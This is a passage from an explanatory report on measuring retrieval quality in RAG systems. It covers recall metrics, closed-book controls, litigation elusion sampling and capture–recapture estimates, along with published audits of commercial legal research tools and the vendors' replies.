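GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers in all three cases, so the median for the same 25 requests fell by two thirds only because models wrote the list of facts. Longer answers tended to score higher on every list, most strongly on the model-written one, where the average rank correlation between length and score was 0.72. (A rank correlation of 1 means that ranking answers by length and by score gives the same order, and 0 means no relationship.) A score of 0.49 or 0.16 is therefore useful for comparing systems on one list, but it isn't an estimate of how much relevant information a system finds in general.

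Fact lists can have the same gap as pooled judgements. At TREC 2025, the facts came from documents that people or models had already judged related, so the lists could not include a fact found only in an overlooked document.

A high score also doesn't mean that people will prefer the answer. In the first batch of 17 requests, human assessors preferred the open-weight system owa-glm5 to sol-research-first on 13, although owa-glm5 covered fewer of the listed facts. Its reports were shorter and easier to read, but Zendel and colleagues couldn't establish that this was the reason. In the second batch, which used different requests and assessor instructions, sol-research-first came out ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

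A low score can also have causes unrelated to retrieval. On a request about rules for using AI in hiring, owa-glm5 ran 12 searches and wrote a 922-word draft. A review step then prompted it to add a citation to the first sentence. It returned only that sentence, and the program accepted those 21 words as the finished report, which scored zero.

### Recall against an exact search

Engineers who build search indexes use "recall" for something else. Index recall is the share of an exact search's top k chunks that an approximate index also returns:

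index recall@k = (number of chunks in both the approximate and the exact top k) / k

Index recall can be 99% when recall of the needed passages is 50%. Suppose a question has four gold passages, and an exact search ranks two of them in its top 100 and the other two at 300 and 2,000. The approximate index returns 99 of the exact top 100 and loses one irrelevant chunk. Its index recall is 99%, but it has found only two of the four gold passages. Tuning the index won't help, because the other two are also outside the exact search's top 100.

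An index can also have low index recall and still find every passage needed to answer the question. If it returns only 40 of the exact top 100 passages, its index recall is 40%, but those 40 may include every gold passage in the corpus.

In *ANN Search* (2026), Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis tested how much low index recall affects answers. They replaced some of the true nearest chunks with others that were almost as close to the question, until index recall fell from 100% to 40%. A model then wrote answers from the chunks. On three datasets with human-written reference answers, the average grade changed by less than 1%. On one of these, HotpotQA, it stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10. On two other datasets, where the reference was the model's own answer from an exact search, the grade fell by at most 1.5%.

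They propose measuring how much further away the returned chunks are, instead of how many are identical to the exact ones. If dᵢ is the distance from the question to the i-th closest chunk and d′ᵢ the distance to the i-th chunk that the index returned, the measure is

1 / (average of d′ᵢ / dᵢ over the k places)

This stayed at 0.93 or higher throughout, which matches the small change in the answers. Depending on the index, reaching 95% on ordinary index recall took on average 1.9 to 9.4 times as many comparisons as reaching 95% on the new measure.

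The result shows that close substitutes often work as well as the exact results, but not that a system can do without needed passages, because the experiment wasn't designed to remove them. Swapping one chunk for another is harmless when many contain the same information. But the pump maker has only one notice, and a chunk at almost the same distance from the question could be about something else. Some of the answers may also have come from the model's memory, since HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia. Averages can also hide cases where a needed passage is missed. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis cite earlier work in which two indexes with similar average recall led to noticeably different answers, because one did very badly on a minority of hard questions.

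### Passages lost while packing the prompt

Benchmarks usually measure recall on the list of search results, but the model reads only what the program puts in the prompt. If the results exceed the token budget, the program has to cut some. It may keep two passages that repeat each other and drop the one that connects them.

*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measured this loss on HotpotQA with a very small budget of 160 tokens. In 7,739 cases, the search's top five results included every gold passage, but in 27% of those cases the text of the answer was missing from the prompt the model read. (One question can account for several cases, because questions were combined with different packing methods and random seeds.) The model gave exactly the right answer in 50% of the cases where the text was present and 11% of those where it was missing.

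The check looks for the answer's exact words, after minor clean-up, so it counts an answer as lost even when the prompt still contains it in other words. Bala notes that this accounts for a minority of the 27%, so the true share is somewhat lower. It would probably be lower still with a normal token budget. The pump maker's five chunks, for example, take up about 4,000 tokens, 25 times as much as Bala allowed.

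Recall still predicted answer quality much better when combined with the check. On HotpotQA, Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variation in answer quality, and adding the check raised this to 25.7%. In a separate test on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one packing method fitted text from more of the gold documents into the prompt than another, but it preserved the answer's words no more often and led to no better answers.

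That test doesn't show that connecting passages are useless. The model had only 3 billion parameters, and a document without the answer's words may still hold the fact that makes the answer certain. The check also fails on questions like the engineer's, whose correct answer is "no", because that word can appear in a prompt whether or not the notice is there.

### The closed-book control

A correct answer counts in favour of retrieval only if the model couldn't have given it without the passages. The closed-book control tests this by asking the same model the same questions with no passages at all. Chen, Bilal and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 mini:

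| Questions | Correct with no passages | Correct with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, based on Wikipedia | 67% | 86% |
| BrowseComp+, obscure facts | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, one figure from a company's filings | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, comparisons between companies | 6% | 63% |

On HotpotQA, retrieval raised the model's score by only 19 points. A system whose search returned nothing useful could still have scored 67%.

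The score on this control depends on how the prompt is worded. GPT-5 mini got 0% on all four sets when it was instructed to use only the supplied context and none was supplied. It got the 67% only when it was instructed to answer from its own knowledge. A tester who deletes the passages but keeps the normal instructions could wrongly conclude that the model can't answer any of the questions without them.

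The control also misses some correct answers given without full evidence. In the LOONG comparisons, the system must identify, for example, which of several named companies had the highest value of some figure. It answered 17 of 50 correctly without retrieving all the evidence, although the model could produce almost none of the figures from memory. The retrieved text contained the winning company's name in 12 of these cases. In the other five it didn't, so the model had picked the right name from those in the question.

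Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, ran the control with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three common multi-hop benchmarks. With no passages, the models answered between 31% and 82% of the questions correctly. They also gave the models only the gold passages, which shows how much a perfect search could add:

possible gain = (accuracy with gold passages) − (accuracy with no passages)

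For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, the possible gain is 83.8% − 50.0%, or 33.8 points. If GPT-5 scored 70% with a real search engine, that engine would have provided 20 of the 33.8 points, or 59% of the possible gain, which can't be calculated from the 70% score alone.

Having a model write new questions only partly solves the problem. GPT-4o mini was told to write questions that required the supplied passages, but the three models still answered 18% to 53% of them from memory. Replacing the names in existing questions and passages with unfamiliar ones, and discarding any question that a model could still answer from memory, lowered the range to between 1% and 17%. But on the HotpotQA version, GPT-5's accuracy with the right passages also fell, from 83.8% to 43.2%. Some of that fall can be explained by GPT-5 being less able to answer from memory, but the new questions may also be harder or less coherent.

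### When recall predicts answer quality

Schwartz and colleagues tested whether a tester needs the total number of relevant documents to predict how good the answers will be. They used datasets in which the total was known, between 2 and 15 per question. GPT-4o mini wrote an answer from the top k documents and graded it from 1 to 5 against an ideal answer based on all the relevant ones. They then compared measures that use the total with measures that don't. With h relevant documents in the top k and N in the whole corpus, two of the measures are

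F = h / (αk + (1 − α)N)

T = (1 − α)h − α(k − h)/k

F combines precision and recall. The paper introduces T, which rewards relevant documents and penalises irrelevant ones without using N. α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the irrelevant documents count.

T predicted the grades about as well as F on most of the data, and sometimes better. But no measure predicted them very well. The best one for each combination of dataset, embedding model and size of k had a rank correlation of 0.22 to 0.60 with the grades. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Schwartz and colleagues chose the α that gave the highest correlation in each case.

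A measure that predicts average quality can still fail to reflect a missing passage. In the pump example, h = 2 and k = 5. With α = 0.5, T is 0.7 whether the corpus contains two relevant passages or three. F is 0.57 with two and 0.50 with three, so it reflects the missing notice, but only if someone already knows that the notice exists.

The link between retrieval quality and answer quality also depends on how the system searches. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 search set-ups with four ways of writing a report, and tested them on 19 complex requests about foreign-language news. It scored each search by the share of needed facts in its top 20 documents (fact recall) and by the general relevance of those documents, and each report by the share of needed facts it stated with a correct citation. The first column of the table compares averages for the 15 set-ups,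 and the other two compare individual results for each request.

| How the system searches | Fact recall, averages | Fact recall, by request | Relevance, by request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with the original request | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| With three queries | 0.59 | 0.29 | −0.01 |
| With ten queries written by a model | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Repeatedly, to fill gaps it notices | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

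The figures are correlations with the report's score. With only 15 set-ups, a correlation below about 0.51 in the first column could easily be due to chance, so only the first two rows show a clear link between average fact recall and average report quality.

The weakest search set-up, BM25 alone, found 54.5% of the needed facts, and a combination of three searches with a reranker found 84.0%. When the system searched once, its reports covered 44.9% of the facts with BM25 and 58.2% with the combination. When it searched repeatedly, they covered 49.0% with either. The recall figures come from searching with the original request, but an agent writes its own queries and reads other documents. For an agent, the recall that matters is that of everything it retrieved during the run.

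On shorter questions, which one good document can often answer, relevance predicted coverage almost as well as fact recall did. How precise the measure needs to be therefore depends on the kind of question. For multi-hop questions, the measure should be complete coverage, because prompts in Banerjee and colleagues' test contained some of the evidence far more often than all of it.

Recall also predicts some qualities of an answer better than others. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a paper on a system for a scientific facility, compared ten language models while keeping retrieval fixed. The share of vital facts in their answers ranged only from 58.1% to 70.3%, but the hallucination rate ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. A firm could therefore improve its search and get more complete answers without reducing hallucinations.

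The language model can matter much more when it also directs the search and writes a long report. In a test on 15 requests, Zendel and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-OSS 120B, and the average quality grade fell from 2.27 to 1.20 out of 3. Ten of their 12 changes to the rest of the system moved the grade by 0.07 or less.

Recall is therefore a good predictor of answer completeness when the system searches once, the model can't answer the questions from memory, the measure counts the facts or passages needed, and those passages reach the prompt. If any of these conditions fails, recall can rise while the answers stay the same, or fall without harming them.

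### Measures that separate the failures

A tester with questions and gold passages can find where a system fails by measuring six things. The example figures are invented and describe 100 multi-hop questions.

| Measure | Example | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with no passages | 20 | Answers that come from memory or guesswork |
| Correct answers with only the gold passages | 90 | Errors the model makes with all the evidence |
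| Complete coverage in an exact search's top k | 70 | Passages that the search ranks too low |
| Complete coverage in the actual index's top k | 69 | Passages lost to approximation |
| Complete coverage in the final prompt | 58 | Passages lost to filtering, reranking or packing |
| Answers that state every needed fact | 55 | Facts that the model received but left out |

In this example, ranking leaves 30 questions without all their evidence, the approximate index adds one more, and the steps between the index and the prompt add another 11. The firm should look at the ranking first and then the packing. Tuning the index would gain it almost nothing. A better language model could fix at most the ten questions that fail even with the gold passages, plus those where the current model leaves out facts it received.

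The last two rows need to be compared question by question, because some of the 55 complete answers may come from the 42 prompts that lacked evidence. For a system that runs several searches, the coverage rows should count everything it retrieved during the run.

For the pump question, the exact search would already fail, but the model would presumably answer correctly if it received all three passages. That would identify the ranking as the cause, provided that whoever marked the gold passages knew about the notice. If they didn't, the question would count as fully covered at every stage, and the answer key would probably contain the wrong answer, "yes".

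## Audits of systems in use

A system in daily use has no list of gold passages for the questions people ask it. Lawyers face a similar problem in US litigation, where each side has to search its own emails and files for documents relevant to the case. Neither side knows how many such documents exist, so lawyers check a search by sampling the documents it left out.

### Counting relevant documents among the discards

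In an elusion test, a reviewer reads a random sample of the documents that the search did not select, and counts the relevant ones. If the search found F relevant documents and left N discards, and r of the n sampled discards are relevant, then

elusion rate = r / n

estimated recall = F / (F + N × r/n)

Suppose a search of 100,000 documents selects 2,000, of which 1,600 are relevant. A reviewer reads 1,500 of the 98,000 documents not selected and finds three relevant ones. The elusion rate is 0.2%, which implies 196 missed documents, and estimated recall is 1,600/1,796, or about 89%.

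Each relevant document in the sample represents about 65 in the discards, so chance has a large effect. With three found in 1,500, the 95% confidence interval is about 40 to 572 missed documents, which puts recall between 74% and 98%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares several ways of calculating such intervals. The recommended method gives about 75% to 97% here.

A small sample can make a search look perfect. If 0.2% of the discarded documents are relevant (the elusion rate), a sample of 100 discards has an 82% chance of containing none, and estimated recall is then 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who test their own search a reason to sample less. Small samples can also bias the estimate. In one of Webber's examples, a search has found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so true recall is 25%. When the tester samples 100 retrieved and 100 discarded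 documents, the estimates average 31%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall either. Opposing parties sometimes agree to stop searching once the rate falls below a benchmark such as 2%. In the example above, a rate of 2% would mean 1,960 missed documents and recall of only 45%. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to review software, recommends a test that also estimates recall.

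The usual sample is about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this to the sample size that gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But when relevant documents are rare, 2 points can be many times the rate the test measures.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows how little such a sample can reveal. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 discarded emails and found two relevant ones. The court's special master, Favro, estimated in the July 2023 ruling, *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502 discards. The 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

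O2COOL then proposed another search term, which found 28 documents, all of them relevant and none in the sample. This led Favro to doubt the test and order Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. But the test used a random sample of only 0.4% of the discards, so even if it was done properly, it had about an 89% chance of missing all 28.

### A court's sampling protocol

Many litigation teams use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018), set out a protocol for testing such reviews. It requires a sample of 3,000 documents from three groups. The group sizes and findings below are invented:

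| Group | Size | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant by the review | 10,000 | 400 of 500 | 8,000 |
| Read by a person and marked irrelevant | 40,000 | 10 of 500 | 800 |
| Excluded by software, unread | 450,000 | 5 of 2,000 | 1,125 |

Estimated recall is 81% (8,000/9,925). The table also shows where the losses occurred. A firm with a RAG system could sample the same way from the chunks that reached the prompt, those the reranker rejected and those the search never returned.

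An expert judges all 3,000 documents without knowing which group each came from. A reviewer who knew that the search had discarded a document might be inclined to call it irrelevant, which would make the search look better. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) compares such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the answer.

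Under the order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. Even experts disagree about which documents are relevant. According to Grossman and Cormack, if one expert read an entire collection and was scored against a second expert's judgements, the first would achieve only about 65% recall. The parties must also consider how new and important the missed documents are. For the pump maker, missing the warranty notice would matter more than missing fifty copies of a routine email.

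The protocol doesn't count anything that keyword searches removed before the review began. Grossman, who signed the order as special master, and Cormack later warned against ignoring such losses. If keyword searches keep 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those, and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. A RAG audit that tests only the reranker would likewise fail to count relevant documents that the initial retrieval missed.

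### Three relevant chunks among a million

Elusion tests work poorly for questions that have only a few relevant chunks each. A RAG system gets thousands of such questions, whereas a lawsuit involves a few broad requests with thousands of relevant documents.

Suppose a question needs three chunks from a corpus of a million, and the search finds two. If a reviewer reads a random sample of 1,500 chunks that the search did not return, there is a 0.15% chance that the sample includes the third. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 950,000. If the sample of 1,500 contains nothing relevant, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the search missed fewer than about 2,000 relevant chunks. Recall for the question could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

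Combining many questions doesn't make missed chunks easier to find. If each question has one missed chunk, the reviewer still has to judge about a million question-chunk pairs, on average, to find one miss.

A firm can instead draw a random sample of questions and look for every chunk relevant to each one. If the search retrieved all of those chunks for 80 of 100 sampled questions, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all questions with complete retrieval is about 71% to 87%. For 16 of 20 questions, the interval is about 56% to 94%.

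### Reading the whole corpus for a few questions

The most thorough way to find every relevant chunk is to read the whole corpus. That is impractical for a person, but a model could read the pump maker's corpus for about $30 per question, or about $3,000 for a hundred questions. Having the model judge each chunk against several questions at once would cost less.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads almost everything. The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) splits up a state's laws and attaches to each provision the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A keyword filter can then remove unlikely provisions to save computation, and a model judges the rest. An audit needs this kind of context too, or the model may dismiss passages like the pump maker's notice.

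The test used 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance in US states. The reference answers came from tables that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling. In 181 cases, STARA answered yes and the attorneys' tables implied no. Afane and colleagues checked all 181 and found that STARA was right in 135. For example, the tables omitted a West Virginia law that lets the state recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits.

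Even an answer key that experts spend months preparing can therefore have many gaps. The gaps were concentrated in certain subjects, particularly the rules on when a state can waive repayment of benefits. Afane and colleagues suggest that the experts missed provisions partly because states use different terms and partly because some provisions are hidden in definitions or cross-references.

STARA also missed provisions, wrongly answering no in 69 cases. Of these, 24 came from two types of question on which states' wording varied widely. The keyword filter had sometimes removed the relevant provision before the model could read it. After the corrections, Afane and colleagues put STARA's recall at 89%. This is probably a little high, because they checked cases where STARA and the tables disagreed, so provisions that both had missed were not counted.

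Answering one question for all fifty states took about 3.3 hours, or about 50 minutes with four tasks running at once. That is too slow for a user waiting for an answer but fast enough for an audit.

### Second searches and capture–recapture

Auditors can save work by searching again for each sampled question and judging only the new results. The second search can, for example, take the top 200 chunks instead of the top five, or match words instead of embeddings. Any relevant chunk it adds shows that the original search missed something, as O2COOL's extra term did. Finding nothing new is much weaker evidence that the original search was complete, because both searches may have missed the same chunk, so the method gives only an upper limit on recall.

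Capture–recapture estimates how many relevant passages two searches both missed. Multiplying the two searches' counts of relevant passages and dividing by the number they share gives an estimated total, and subtracting the distinct passages already found gives the number missed. The method assumes that every item is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains.

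Suppose 100 relevant passages exist across a set of questions. Each of two searches has a 90% chance of finding any of the 60 easy ones and a 20% chance of finding any of the 40 hard ones. On average, the results are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each search | 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.2 | 62 |
| Found by both | 60 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.04 | about 50 |
| Estimated total | 62 × 62 / 50.2 | about 77 |
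| Estimated recall of one search | 62 / 77 | 81% |
| True recall of one search | 62 / 100 | 62% |

The searches are independent for any given passage, but they tend to find the same easy passages, so the estimate is still 19 points too high. Even their combined results, about 74 passages, would appear 96% complete.

The standard formulas can also underestimate the total for purely mathematical reasons. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, found that widely used estimates are often too low, and substantially wrong in some published applications.

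The estimated total can also be too high. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) notes that classical methods may overestimate the total if one contributor to a shared database adds many items at once. Similarly, if a lexical search and an embedding search are good at finding different passages, their results will overlap little, which makes the estimated total too high and the estimated recall too low.

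*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when a document review can end. Its cautious version uses the 95% interval instead of the estimate alone. The interval allows for sampling error but can't fully correct for passages that almost no search would find. In a RAG audit, a low capture–recapture estimate of recall is a useful warning, but a high one isn't reassuring unless other checks support it.

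### Passages that hardly any query brings up

The methods so far start with a question and look for its passages. Retrievability starts with a passage and measures how easily queries bring it up:

retrievability of chunk d = number of queries in a chosen set that return d in the top k

Suppose the pump maker takes 10,000 past questions and records the top five chunks for each. That makes 50,000 places, enough for each of its 50,000 chunks to appear once. But if 500 popular chunks take up half of the places, only 25,000 remain for the other 49,500 chunks, so at least 24,500 never appear.

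Many of those chunks may not need to be retrieved, such as old drafts or the minutes of an office move. The firm should look for documents that ought to affect answers, such as amendments, recalls and safety notices. The warranty notice would stand out because it changed the cover on every pump but no warranty question had retrieved it. A tester would only need to know that a notice changing warranty terms should appear in some answers about warranties, not that it answers the engineer's question.

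An audit's result depends on the queries used. Past questions show what staff ask but include few rare problems. Questions that a model writes from each chunk can cover every document, but they make documents seem easier to find than they are. A high score can also mislead, because a chunk may be retrieved often for irrelevant questions but missed when it is needed.

### Auditing by user group, document type and date

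A good average can hide a group of questions on which the search usually fails. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions need only manuals, and the search finds everything needed for 95% of them. The other 100 also need a notice, and the search finds everything needed for 45% of those. The overall rate of complete coverage is still 90%.

A small random sample would measure the second group poorly. With 100 sampled questions, about ten would need a notice, and if the search succeeded on six of those, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 26% to 88%. The firm can test more questions from the rare group, then weight each group's result by its share of real use to calculate the overall figure.

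The access filter gives each user group a different collection to search, so the tester should run questions through an account from each group. The expected results for each account should include only passages it may read. If one of these passages is missing from the actual results, the tester should check whether the filter or the ranking removed it. New staff and experienced engineers may also phrase the same question differently, even if they have the same permissions.

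Some document types, such as scanned pages, tables, emails and short notices, can cause problems for retrieval. A type may also be missing from the index. In Afane and colleagues' test, STARA searched only statutes, so even a better ranking could not have found the rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada set in regulations or policy documents.

An audit should include questions about recently changed documents, since the index may be out of date, and questions about old documents that later ones have replaced. STARA cited a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The formula was still in the state's code, so there was no obvious reason for the search to exclude it.

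### What to log

If the pump engineer complains about a wrong answer a month later, the firm needs to know what the model saw at the time. Asking the question again isn't enough, since the documents, permissions or model may have changed. A complete log would contain:

- the question, the time, the user's account and the permissions in force
- every search query that the program or model wrote
- the versions of the index, the embedding model and the chunking program
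- the ranked candidates and their scores before and after the access filter and the reranker, to a depth of perhaps 200
- the exact prompt, including instructions, the order of the chunks and any text cut to fit
- the version and settings of the model, and its answer

The firm needs the candidate list to distinguish a chunk in sixth place from one that the search never returned. It also needs a dated record of which document versions were in the index, so that it can tell whether the notice was missing from the corpus or present but not retrieved.

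The court's Broiler Chicken order includes disclosures that would be useful in such a record. Parties had to identify their search software and its version, the common words its index ignored, and any additional rules for removing documents. They also had to report files they could not open, for example because of encryption. A RAG system may likewise have skipped a file that people assume it can search.

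The log needs little storage. At about four characters per token, the 4,000 tokens of company text in each of the pump maker's prompts take up 16 kilobytes, so 500 questions a day would add 8 megabytes a day. Confidentiality is a bigger problem, since the log will contain everything users have retrieved. The firm has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. Storing only references to documents would expose less, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct a prompt after someone deleted a source.

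### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Customers and independent researchers usually see a system's answers but not its logs. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) carried out this kind of outside audit on three commercial tools for US lawyers. Two of them, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, search large collections of laws and court decisions, while the third, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only articles and guides by its publisher's lawyers.

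The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions according to the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the answers by hand. Someone who hadn't seen their grades also graded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

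In this study, a hallucination was an answer that contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An incomplete answer was a refusal or a correct answer without sources.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But Practical Law's low rate came largely from not giving complete answers, and nearly half of the complete answers it did give were hallucinations.

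These figures are for products from 2024. Magesh and colleagues saw the tools change during the study, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the tests.

### The vendors' objections

LexisNexis replied that the researchers had not contacted it and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said it promised real, linked citations, not perfection. A link to a real case is some protection against invented cases, but the linked case may not support the answer. For example, Lexis+ AI once described a ruling as good law while citing the decision that had overturned it.

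Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools, had a stronger objection to the first version of the study, which tested only one of them, Practical Law. In a statement published by infoDOCKET, the company said that Practical Law was not intended for research in primary law. But the company had refused three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results came out, and that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

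Thomson Reuters responded to the updated study by reporting about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which used questions like those its customers ask. It suggested that the study had included types of question that the tool rarely or never receives. Mike Dahn, who wrote that response, later argued that companies should talk about "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only something made up. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) also wanted more discussion of how much harm the errors do.

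The company's result and the study's could both be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and state that their rates don't estimate how often errors occur in everyday use. They were testing claims that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and a few errors on fair questions are enough to refute those claims. The 90% figure is harder to assess because the company's response doesn't include the questions, answers or grades.

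### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A later test had better results but left out the largest vendors. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. Their overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

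Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, so the published scores may come from a favourable selection. Some of the companies Vals AI tested are also its customers. Most importantly for retrieval, the questions stated which jurisdiction to search, so Vals AI acknowledges that the test may not have fully measured the tools' ability to find sources.

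Alexi, Midpage and ChatGPT responded a total of 18 times that they couldn't find the right documents. Even if each of those answers had scored zero, they would explain only about 2 of the roughly 20 points the products lost on accuracy. The remaining errors came without such a warning, though the test can't separate missed documents from bad reasoning. On the 14 questions about more than one jurisdiction, scores averaged 14 points lower.

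Afane and colleagues also ran their unemployment insurance questions on newer Westlaw and LexisNexis products that compare laws across states. In the table, recall is how often the tool answered yes when the correct answer was yes.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
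| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with the attorneys' tables corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw answered yes to almost everything, so its 91% doesn't show that it found 91% of the laws. It often cited a statute on a similar subject, such as deductions for child support instead of food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error when it left Alabama off its list of states that can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, although an Alabama statute allows this. A lawyer reading the list would conclude that Alabama doesn't allow the deduction.

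The comparison has some weaknesses. Some of the researchers had helped to develop STARA. Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per query forced the researchers to shorten the background to each question. They also corrected STARA's score for errors in the attorneys' tables, but not the other systems' scores. On three questions that they checked for all the systems, 3 of 8 apparent false alarms from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw were correct. Such errors are unlikely to account for the whole gap, but the exact scores for the commercial tools are uncertain.

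Court records give no error rate for these tools. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Afane and colleagues also note that most reported incidents came from consumer chatbots. The tracker probably misses omissions too, since an opposing lawyer can discover that a cited case doesn't exist but may never notice that a brief left out a real one.

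### How far outsiders can trace an error to a missed document

Magesh and colleagues could see little beyond the answers and the retrieved documents, which the three tools displayed. They compared the documents with each answer and identified likely causes of the hallucinations. Several causes could apply to the same answer.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
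| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Practical Law (the first row multiplied by each tool's hallucination rate). The tools were therefore much closer on this measure than in their overall hallucination rates, and most of Westlaw's extra errors came from misreading the text it retrieved.

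When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. When asked about a lawsuit over a plane crash, Practical Law found material on procedure in bankruptcy and patent cases but nothing on negligence.

The causes of other errors were unclear because the tools didn't show which parts of a document had reached the model or how many passages the search had returned. When asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI cited a case about tax court deadlines. The excerpt given to the model may have lacked the key information, or the model may have failed to use it. For Practical Law's errors, another possible cause is that its collection didn't contain the needed source.

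The 6% to 8% also excludes many omissions. The graders marked a partly correct answer as correct even if it didn't fully address the question, so an answer that missed an exception to a rule could still pass. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes checking each claim in an answer against the retrieved text, but this can't find an exception that is missing from both. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also consider the authority that a tool omitted. To do so, they need an independent list of the authority it should have found.

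An outsider with such a list can learn more by changing how the questions are asked. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions in two ways, once for all states together and once for three states at a time. Half of the answers changed, and accuracy was 66% for all states together and 83% for three at a time. The laws were the same in both cases, so a gap in the collection probably doesn't explain the errors that disappeared. The narrower search may have found more, or the model may have done better with fewer states to handle, and some answers may have changed by chance.

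An auditor could also ask about the missing document by name. If Lexis+ AI can quote the Alabama statute and explain it correctly, the statute is in the collection and the model can interpret it, so the original error was most likely a retrieval miss. If it can't find the statute even by name, the collection may lack it or the search may be unable to reach it, and only the vendor could tell which from its index and logs.
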